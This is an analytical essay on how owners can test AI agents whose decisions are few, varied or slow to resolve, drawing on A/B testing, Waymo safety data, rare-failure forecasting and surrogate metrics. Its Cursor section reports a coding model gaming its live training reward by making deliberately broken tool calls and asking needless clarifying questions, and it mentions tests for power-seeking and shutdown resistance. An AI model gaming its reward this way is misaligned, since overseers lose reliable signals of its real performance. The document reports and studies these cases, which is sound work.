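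For agents, the ratio of the results' standard deviation to their average matters most. If the two are equal, an owner needs 400 decisions per version to detect a 20% improvement in the average. If the standard deviation is ten times the average, as it was for the retailers, the owner needs 40,000. The agent that invests in new companies has about this ratio if one investment in a hundred pays off. At ten investments a year, its test would last 4,000 years.

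### The case for many small tests

When a few customers spend far more than the rest, every comparison is noisier, which favours large tests. But a small test can be enough when one idea is far better than the others, because even a noisy comparison will find an effect that large.

In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) asked how a company with many ideas should divide a limited number of users among tests. Suppose the share of ideas worth more than x is proportional to 1/x^α when x is large, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. A test with n users has a standard error proportional to 1/√n. A cautious company that adopts only ideas whose measured value is several standard errors above zero will then catch nearly all the ideas worth more than some multiple of 1/√n. Adding up the value of these ideas gives an expected gain from a small test proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

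If α = 2, the gain grows with √n. Dividing N users among 100 ideas then yields 100 × √(N/100) = 10√N, ten times as much as testing one idea on all of them. If α = 5, the gain grows with n², and the same division yields 100 × (N/100)² = N²/100, a hundredth as much. Dividing the users yields more when α is below 3 and less when α is above 3.

In *A/B Testing* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, Azevedo and colleagues used about 1,500 experiments at Bing to estimate that α there lies between 1 and 2. They concluded that Bing should test more ideas, with fewer users for each, but warned against applying the estimate to newer or smaller products, let alone to entirely different settings. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues gave similar advice for Netflix, even though they modelled the quality of its ideas with a thin-tailed bell curve.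 If tests cost nothing, Netflix should run many more, smaller tests and accept weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.05. The advice is less clear-cut once tests have a cost.

This partly applies to AI agents, since an owner could sensibly try 20 very different designs briefly if one might be several times better than the others. But the average Bing test had about 20 million users, so even a test a hundred times smaller would have 200,000 users. The model also ignores the company's gains and losses during the test. Ignoring them is reasonable for a search page, but a brief trial of an acquisition agent could include a ruinous purchase.

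### Choosing a version without proof

An owner who must use one version or the other may not need a statistically significant result. Feit and Berman (2019), in *Test & Roll*, consider a marketer who tries two versions on some of a fixed group of customers and then gives everyone else the version that did better. A longer test makes the final choice more reliable, but it also exposes more people to the worse version and leaves fewer to benefit from the better one. Write r for σ²/τ², where σ is the standard deviation of single outcomes and τ is how much the marketer expects the averages of different versions to vary. The most profitable number of customers to test in each group, out of a population of N, is

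n* = √(Nr/4 + 9r²/16) − 3r/4

Suppose an owner expects to make 100 decisions. Each succeeds or fails, so σ is about 0.5. The owner thinks success rates vary between versions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so τ = 0.1. Then r = 25 and n* = 12.5. The owner should try each version 12 or 13 times and give the remaining 75 or so decisions to whichever version has done better.

By Feit and Berman's formulas, this plan yields about 2.4 more successes than choosing a version at random, while knowing the better version from the start would yield 5.6 more. The test therefore captures a little over 40% of the possible benefit, using about 3% of the 400 decisions per version in the earlier calculation. But the owner will still end up with the worse version about 30% of the time.

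Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give an example of a firm with 1,000 business units, such as shops. A standard power calculation gives a sample size of 890 units for testing an idea, but the most profitable test uses 110 if testing in all 1,000 would cost 1% of revenue. They note that with other numbers the power calculation could give too small a sample.

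These results weaken the claim that owners can learn nothing from a few dozen decisions, but they depend on τ, which marketers estimate from earlier tests. An owner whose agent makes ten decisions a year has few earlier tests and would have to guess its value.

### Ruling out a disaster

Even an owner who knows which version has the better average may not know whether it will occasionally ruin the company. Suppose that a disaster has the same probability p at every decision. The chance of n decisions in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5%, the owner can reject that value of p with 95% confidence, because such a clean record would be too surprising. The largest value that survives satisfies

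(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

Thirty acquisitions without a disaster are therefore compatible with a disaster rate of almost 10%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 300 decisions without a disaster, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000. If one disaster occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7.

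*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

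Some aircraft systems have to be far more reliable than a car, with at most one dangerous failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, a test to demonstrate this would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one machine. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two researchers on software reliability, concluded in 1993 that testing alone cannot show such reliability before a system enters service.

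Their argument also implies that a clean record is weak evidence by itself. If someone starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is only about one half. An agent that has made 30 decisions without a disaster would have roughly even odds of making 30 more without one. To be more confident, an owner needs good reasons to trust the agent that come from something other than the record.

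### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has collected enough miles to measure some fairly rare events. It reported in June 2026 that, over more than 220 million driverless miles through the end of March, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (Waymo, 2026). Its newest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and put the reduction at 95%, with about 3 such crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate.

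Luck can't plausibly explain the difference between 3 crashes and 58, but it could explain the result for a single city, where the cars have driven fewer miles. By March they had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash. At the human rate, the expected number over that distance is 1.2, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−1.2), or 30%, so human drivers of average skill would often have done as well.

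This comparison uses a benchmark of human crash rates, and nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo cars and human drivers. Waymo takes the human rates from police records in the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but it does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo also produces the comparison itself, though it publishes the underlying data and its methods have passed peer review. These are real weaknesses, but the human rate of serious crashes is about 20 times Waymo's, so flaws in the benchmark would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

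Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, so it does not yet report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles they require, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Meanwhile, Waymo cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

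Even Waymo cannot learn much from its road data about whether a new software release causes fewer serious crashes than the last. The published figures combine many releases, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. Suppose one release has serious crashes at the present rate of about 0.011 per million miles and another has them at twice that rate. By the sample-size rule, telling them apart would take roughly 2 billion miles per release, or about ten years of driving for the whole fleet at its present 4 million miles a week. Waymo instead judges each release before launch by a separate set of safety tests.

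Waymo could measure serious crashes because its cars drive a vast distance, miles of city driving are much alike, and a crash is obvious within seconds. An agent that buys five companies a year has none of these advantages.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

An owner can learn more from a test by measuring how close the system came to failing, as well as counting failures. This is possible for language models because they pick words at random, with probabilities that researchers can calculate. A model that refuses a dangerous request a hundred times may still have a small chance of complying the next time.

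Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in much larger samples than they test. They calculate the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each query (a request to the model), then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. They can do this because the risk of the worst query often grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases. This result comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values.

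In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. Jones and colleagues fit an equivalent pattern to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

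They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

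Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any of the instructions led it to seek power or resist being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

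Researchers can easily calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in countless ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total probability of any harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained to be safe, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

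Trying each request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves often. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original would give it once in 100,000 times, each appearance counts as only 1/10,000. The weighted average estimates how often the original model misbehaves. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition and could estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

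They then had another model reword the requests and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 versions to forecast the worst risk among the rest. The forecasts were good, but the rewording also showed that results can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised a model's chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%.

Both methods assume that the test queries come from the same source as the queries the system will receive in use. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, and a pattern that holds over that range might not hold beyond it. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights and a second model that can recognise harm, and they tested it only on single replies, not on agents that act over many steps.

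An owner whose agent makes only ten real decisions a year may still be able to run thousands of test cases, which is their appeal. A reviewer can recognise on sight that an agent has deleted customer records or paid a stranger's invoice, so the owner could estimate how often such disasters would happen. But a reviewer can't recognise a purchase that looks sensible and fails three years later, and neither method can calculate the probability of one.

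## Unlike decisions: when results can be pooled

An agent that buys five companies a year for one owner may be one of thousands of copies. The vendor can give version A to a random half of its customers and version B to the other half, then pool each group's results and compare them. If this works, it removes most of the difficulties with small samples.

Companies can already buy tools for such tests. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, now lets engineers compare agent versions on live traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026). AWS's *Run an A/B test with target-based routing*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, compares two versions of a customer-support agent that use different models. The system assigns each conversation to one version throughout, and an automated evaluator scores the finished conversation for helpfulness.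 The guide's sample output shows a significant win for the new version after only 24 conversations with the old one and 6 with the new. With so few conversations, even a real improvement would probably look larger than it is, but a busy support desk could soon collect thousands.

### A coding agent that changes every five hours

The best evidence that owners can steer agents in this way comes from Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX has since renamed it Grok Build, as Smith reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026). Cursor's own model, Composer, reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains it on the reactions of its users. (RL is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward.)

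Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor trains its model on real users' interactions instead. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' exchanges with the current version. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards, uses these to adjust the model's weights, and runs a set of tests to check whether the model has become worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

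The company also ran an A/B test of the improved model. The agent's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. But if about half of all edits normally stay in the code, the usual sample-size rule requires about 31,000 edits per version to detect the 2.28% increase, which is not many for a popular coding tool.

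Training on live users also went wrong in two ways. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid a bad score on a hard task, where it would probably have failed, by making a broken call. Training favoured deliberately broken calls until Cursor began to count them as failures. The second problem came from a reward that depended partly on the edits Composer made. Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a clarifying question instead of writing code. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply if the team had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

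Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more opportunities to cheat in live use than in a simulation, but that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating simply raises the score, whereas real users complain when their work isn't done, so each attempt to game the reward in effect becomes a bug report. That seems right for Composer, where a falling rate of edits stands out over a huge number of interactions. An acquisition agent might likewise put off risky purchases by asking for more information, but five cases a year would not show whether it was being prudent or avoiding a penalty.

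Composer's work suits experiments in almost every respect. It makes very many edits, a programmer can usually undo a bad one, and users respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They think the feedback will also be clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model as better at sustained work on long tasks, so the move to longer tasks is under way.

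Much clearer feedback can make up for getting it less often. If results arrive a sixteenth as often, the effect must be four times as large relative to the noise for a test to take the same time. This is plausible when a user judges a working program instead of one changed line. But it is hard to imagine feedback clear enough to make up for going from thousands of edits an hour to one contract every five years.

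### What the average is an average of

Even a very large test answers a narrower question than an owner may want to ask. Statisticians usually explain this with potential outcomes, an approach that Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. For any case i, let Yᵢ(A) be the result if version A handles it and Yᵢ(B) the result if version B does. The effect of using B instead of A in that case is

Yᵢ(B) − Yᵢ(A)

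Only one version can handle the case, so nobody sees both results. Paul Holland, another statistician, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

Random assignment gets around this for groups. B's average result minus A's is an estimate of

(1/N) × the sum of Yᵢ(B) − Yᵢ(A) over all N cases

This is an average over the cases that happened to arise during the test. It doesn't measure the effect in any one case or the average over a different set of cases.

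Suppose that version B of a negotiating agent drives a harder bargain than version A. On small contracts, which are 95% of the total, this gains 1 unit of profit (say, $1,000) per contract. On the other 5%, which are large, the supplier walks away and the company loses 30 units. The average effect is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55

so B is the worse version. But the chance that a run of 20 contracts contains no large one is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In more than a third of such runs, B would look better on every single contract. By the rule of three, the owner would have to give B about 60 contracts to be 95% sure of seeing even one large loss.

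A vendor with a million contracts has no such trouble, because about 50,000 of them will be large. But its average result depends on the share of contracts that are large. Version B is better on average whenever that share is below 1 in 31. Suppose instead that only 1% of its customers' contracts are large. The vendor's test will then show, correctly and precisely, that B gains 0.69 units per contract, and the vendor will launch it. A manufacturer for whom 20% of contracts are large will lose 5.2 units per contract as a result. More data wouldn't prevent this, because it would only make the vendor's average more precise, and that average doesn't apply to the manufacturer's mix of contracts.

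The vendor can fix this by analysing large and small contracts separately. It would find that B is better for small contracts and A for large ones, and could use each where it works best. This is an advantage of scale, since the manufacturer could never have collected the evidence alone. But the vendor has to suspect that size matters before it can divide the cases by size. Contracts also differ in length, country, industry, the number of alternative suppliers and much else. Twenty yes-or-no features divide cases into more than a million kinds, so a million contracts would average less than one per kind.

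### Which cases count as alike

The manufacturer's next contract belongs to many classes. Suppose it is a five-year contract for a part that only two suppliers make. Version B may have done better than A in 60% of comparisons over all contracts, 52% over five-year contracts, and 35% over five-year contracts with only two possible suppliers. Each figure correctly describes its class, but B did better in the first two classes and A did better in the third. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which class to use the reference class problem. The narrowest class resembles the new contract most closely, but it may contain only 20 past cases, while the widest contains a million.

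Statisticians call a set of results exchangeable for someone if, given what that person knows about the cases before seeing the results, they would give every ordering of those results the same probability. For example, if a manager has no reason to think that any one of three refund requests from the same queue is harder than the others, then the manager should consider "right, right, wrong" as likely as "wrong, right, right", and two successes are evidence about the third request. If the manager learns that the third customer has a history of fraud, the requests are no longer exchangeable, although the agent hasn't changed. Exchangeability is a judgement that depends on what someone knows, so no test can establish it automatically.

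Within an experiment, random assignment makes the cases that A handled exchangeable with the cases that B handled. But the owner wants to apply the result to future cases, which aren't selected at random and may differ from the test cases for many reasons.

One reason is that people give an agent different work once it has proved reliable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. In a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions, the estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25% on average between October 2025 and April 2026. That increase is gradual, and coding tasks worth 25% more are probably much like the earlier ones. But a good test result can itself change the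 cases an agent handles, by leading the owner to delegate harder ones.

Decisions that differ overall may still share some steps. In any acquisition, an agent has to read accounts, add up debts, and report what it found. Checking whether it copied a figure correctly is the same kind of task in every acquisition, audit, or loan application. A vendor could pool millions of such steps and learn very precisely which version makes fewer mistakes. This is probably the best reply to the claim that large decisions are too dissimilar to learn from. An owner would be right to prefer the version that misreads fewer balance sheets, even if no two of its decisions are comparable. But pooling helps only with steps that recur, which excludes the judgement that two companies will be worth more together than apart, and that judgement may determine most of the result.

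### Partial pooling

An owner can take a middle course between treating all cases as alike and treating every kind separately. Suppose a vendor's agent succeeds in 70% of negotiations on average, and customers' true success rates vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For one customer, 6 of 12 negotiations succeeded. Complete pooling would put this customer's success rate at 70%, ignoring its own record, while no pooling would put it at 50%, ignoring all other customers.

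A hierarchical model takes a weighted average of the two. It treats each customer's true rate as a draw from one common distribution, and gives the customer's own record the weight

w = n / (n + σ²/ω²)

Here n is the number of results from that customer, σ² is the variance of single results, and ω² (omega squared) is the variance between customers. In the example, σ² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and ω² is 0.1² = 0.01, so w = 12/(12 + 21) = 0.36. The estimate is 0.36 × 50% + 0.64 × 70%, or about 63%. If the customer had held 400 negotiations with the same 50% success rate, w would be 0.95 and the estimate 51%.

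This method, called partial pooling, gives more accurate estimates across many customers than either extreme, because a record as poor as 6 out of 12 is often partly bad luck. But the customer's own experience contributes little, and the rest of what the vendor knows comes from other customers. The 12 negotiations reduce the standard deviation of the vendor's uncertainty about this customer from 10 points to 8.

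The method therefore also needs exchangeability between customers, not just between cases. Before seeing any results, the vendor must have no reason to expect this customer to differ from the others in a particular direction. If the others buy office supplies and this one negotiates mergers, the vendor has no justification for moving this customer's estimate towards 70%. Twelve results are also too few to reveal the mistake, since an agent with a true success rate of 70% would do this badly about 12% of the time. A statistician can add deal size to the model, but this helps only if other customers have made deals of that size.

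*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies hierarchical models to tests of AI systems. The paper is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An agent can use hundreds of dollars of computing on a single task, so testers often have fewer than 20 results of a given kind. They can learn more from these by combining them with results from related tasks.

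In one of their examples, an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The plain average, which describes performance on this collection of questions, is about 78% because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates performance in a typical domain, which it puts midway between the two scores. A company that wants the model only for coding should use neither average.

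The example also shows that the result can depend heavily on the assumptions. Luettgau and colleagues' model starts with the assumption that domains probably differ by only a few percentage points, but these two differed by 37. With thousands of questions, the data easily outweighed the assumption. With a dozen questions in each domain, the model would have kept the two estimates close together, and a reader would have concluded that Claude was about equally good at both. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking before the analysis whether such assumptions are reasonable. This is good advice for someone who has seen many similar tests, but it is hard to apply to acquisitions by AI agents because nobody has seen many similar ones.

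*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses *HiBayES* to check whether an AI test can end early without changing its conclusions. The analysis pools several comparisons, so the others can help settle one that is inconclusive on its own. This is useful to an owner when the comparisons are alike, but when they differ, pooling replaces an inconclusive result with an answer to a different question.

### How many of an agent's actions are consequential

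If agents mostly do small, common tasks, vendors can pool nearly all the results that matter. In the most direct measurement so far, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or sending a message) from late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, like an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Nearly half were for software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to catch by running the code.

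On these figures, most of what agents did at the time suited A/B tests well. But the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher than the share of calls that are irreversible. If each task takes 124 calls to read documents and one call to sign a contract, only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, but every task includes one. Anthropic could not group calls into tasks, so it could not measure how often this happens. Its breakdown by type of task also leaves out anything that only a few customers do, and these rare tasks are the hardest to pool. On the other hand, some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real actions.

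People were also less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, but warns that Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none. Anthropic expects agents that combine high risk with high autonomy to become more common.

Newer evidence suggests the same. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 publicly available tools that developers can connect to agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something in the outside world, rather than just reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of them support work of medium importance, such as editing files, but finance is an exception. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, reports that the number of tool packages able to make payments grew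 from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Downloads measure what developers install, which may differ a lot from what agents do every day.

Even the word "irreversible" is hard to apply. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes by how irreversible their effects are. They put 62% in the lowest class, which includes tools that only read data, and 21% in the highest, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with the help of an AI system, the new ratings matched the old ones for only 75 and were higher for 67. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could see a change and who could repair it. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what happens afterward. Restoring yesterday's copy of a file undoes an agent's edit, but it also erases whatever a colleague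 has added since.

Waghmare and Sufi counted tools and Anthropic counted calls, so their figures of 21% and 0.8% don't contradict each other. But if careful reviewers disagree about half of the tools, the 0.8% estimate could change considerably depending on the definition. The evidence suggests that consequential actions are a small but probably growing share of what agents do, and nobody has yet measured what share of consequential *decisions* agents make.

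### Who can run the experiment

An owner can normally both judge a system by its results and change it. A company that buys its agent from a vendor can see how its contracts turn out and can cancel its subscription, but only the vendor can retrain the model.

A company that makes a dozen large decisions a year has too few to learn much from its own experiment. The vendor has enough cases, but it often can't see how they ended. Anthropic, for instance, could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place. Cursor avoids this problem because programmers accept or reject Composer's edits inside Cursor's own product. To learn from supply contracts, the vendor would need thousands of customers to report, years later, whether they were glad they signed. Customers might agree in return for a better agent, but many would hesitate to tell a company that also serves their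 competitors how their acquisitions went.

When the vendor sees results, it also decides what counts as better. Its average gives most weight to the customers with the most cases, which is why the manufacturer in the earlier example got the wrong negotiator. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work. This would help a bank with thousands of programmers, whose daily edits supply plenty of training data, but a board that buys one company every few months supplies hardly any.

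Pooling also makes the vendor's own choices matter more. Stein warns that many agents run on the same underlying model, so a fault in it affects every agent built on it, and one bad update could cause failures at many companies at once. Even ten thousand small decisions carry correlated risks when copies of one version make them all. A staged release catches only the faults that show up before the wider release.

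Rapid improvement also creates a problem for the customer. A vendor releasing a version every five hours could release more than 1,700 a year. If a company makes 12 large decisions a year, a different version would make each one, and the company's record would cover 12 agents it can no longer use. The company could ask the vendor to keep one version fixed, but it would then miss the improvements the vendor learned from everyone else.

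## Slow outcomes: what early measures can stand in for

A vendor whose agents sign supply contracts for thousands of customers may have plenty of cases, but each contract takes years to turn out well or badly. Online platforms face a milder delay. They want people to keep using the service for years, but most of their tests end within weeks. They therefore judge changes by proxy metrics, and they have collected much evidence about when to trust those metrics.

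Sigerson and colleagues describe a typical task as using one week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. The simplest method is to use the early effect on the same quantity as the prediction, perhaps multiplied by a fixed factor. If the number of daily users rises by 1% in the first week, the platform assumes that it will still be up by about 1% after six months. A more elaborate method combines several early measurements into a surrogate index, a prediction of the late outcome from one or more proxy metrics.

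### The surrogacy condition

Medical researchers have long had this problem. A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so they would like to measure tumour size instead. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when this is legitimate. Under his definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a valid test of whether the treatment affects the early measure must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main requirement, now called the surrogacy condition, is that the early measures account for the whole effect of the treatment on the late outcome.

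Write W for the version a person receives, S for the early measures and Y for the late outcome. The condition is then

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The condition is that once you know a person's early measure S, knowing which version they got doesn't help predict the slow outcome Y. Tumour size fails this condition for a drug that shrinks tumours but also damages the heart, because among patients with equally small tumours, those who took the drug will die sooner.

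Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to use several early measures together. Their method needs two sets of data. The experiment supplies W and S, but it is too recent to supply Y. Older records supply S and Y for other people, but not W. The analyst first uses the older records to estimate μ(s), the average late outcome among people whose early measures equal s. This function is the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates μ(S) for everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups:

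τ̂ = (average of μ(S) in the treatment group) − (average of μ(S) in the control group)

Here τ̂ (tau-hat) is the estimated effect on the late outcome. Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes will raise its high school graduation rate. In older records, each extra point on the mathematics test is associated with a 0.4 percentage point higher graduation rate, and each extra point on the reading test with a 0.2 percentage point higher rate. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, then τ̂, the estimated effect on graduation, is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 percentage points.

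The calculation also requires comparability, which means the same early measures must predict the same late outcome in the experiment as in the older records.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside, a randomised trial with about 5,400 people had found that the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over nine years. They set the later Riverside results aside and built an index from 13,725 people at three other sites. From only the first six quarters of Riverside data, the index predicted an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the effect in those six quarters would last gives 11.7 points, which is far too high because the benefit faded. The index needed all six quarters, though, and with one quarter of data it predicted only 1.1 points.

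This result is impressive, especially since Riverside pushed people to take any job while the other sites put more weight on training. But Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because someone had followed the participants for nine years. They suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-run results, so that people evaluating the next job-training programme can use one without waiting.

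### Why the data cannot confirm it

Until the late outcome arrives, the experiment lacks Y and the older records lack W, so nobody observes W, S and Y for the same person. The data therefore cannot show whether the version still affects the late outcome once the early measures are known. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions together have no testable consequences in this situation. They also show that if surrogacy might fail and the late outcome can take any value, the data do not rule out an effect of any size. Bounds on the effect are informative only when the outcome itself has a limited range, for example when it is either yes or no.

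Surrogacy fails if part of the effect bypasses the early measures. For example, smaller classes may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores miss. Comparability can also fail. Athey and colleagues describe a shop whose index is based on informative advertisements, where people who clicked were likely to buy. If the shop then tests a clickbait advertisement, clicks rise and the index predicts more sales, although nobody has become more interested in the product. Adding time spent on the shop's website to the index would probably reduce the error.

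A hidden common cause is harder to deal with. People with a lot of free time click more this week and are also more likely to be around next year, so an index built from ordinary records wrongly attributes the effect of free time to the clicks. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this can happen even when the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. A platform may then see short-term engagement rise while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, in which estimates from ordinary records were often wrong and sometimes had the wrong sign.

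Finally, a permanent change to a platform keeps affecting users after the test ends. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that this continued exposure can break the condition, because measurements from the first two weeks can't include the change's effects in the tenth week.

Kallus and Mao (2020) write in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* that strong surrogate conditions "almost always fail in practice". An index that is slightly wrong may still lead to the right decision nearly every time, and a company can find out how often by comparing decisions based on the index with the late outcomes once they arrive.

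### What two weeks predict at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made this comparison at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. The 200 tests were of the algorithms that personalise what each member sees, with 1,098 arms, meaning groups that received a new version. For each arm, they used the first 14 days of data to predict the average daily outcome over 63 days, then compared the prediction with what happened. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether the effect was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither.

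This figure makes the index look better than it is, because most of the changes had no significant effect. Always predicting "no effect" would have matched the 63-day results about 79% of the time. The launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes that a team would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significantly positive effect at 63 days, and none was significantly harmful. The team would have launched 65% of the changes that merited a launch on the 63-day results.

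Netflix can accept missing a third of its good ideas because shorter tests let it try more of them. It would need about 53% more tests to find the same number of improvements (1/0.65 ≈ 1.53), and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the faster cycle is probably worth it.

But this was a fairly easy test of the index. The first 14 days are part of the 63, so more than a fifth of the period it had to predict had already passed. All the experiments also involved the same kind of change at the same company, and two months is short compared with the length of a supply contract.

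*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with customers' actual revenue after 18 months. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from the true ones. Targeting customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Targeting by the index gave results similar to targeting by the true 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

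### When the early result has the wrong sign

Sigerson and colleagues report that the experts at a workshop agreed that a change that looks good early rarely turns out to be harmful later. They cite a Microsoft team that in 2012 could not find any experiment where a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Effects change in size much more often. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. On Pandora, the effects of more advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

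The exceptions cluster in three areas: the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and pricing. The best-documented cases involve quality:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality rules from the feed of a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
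| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months, then exceeded that of the comparison group |
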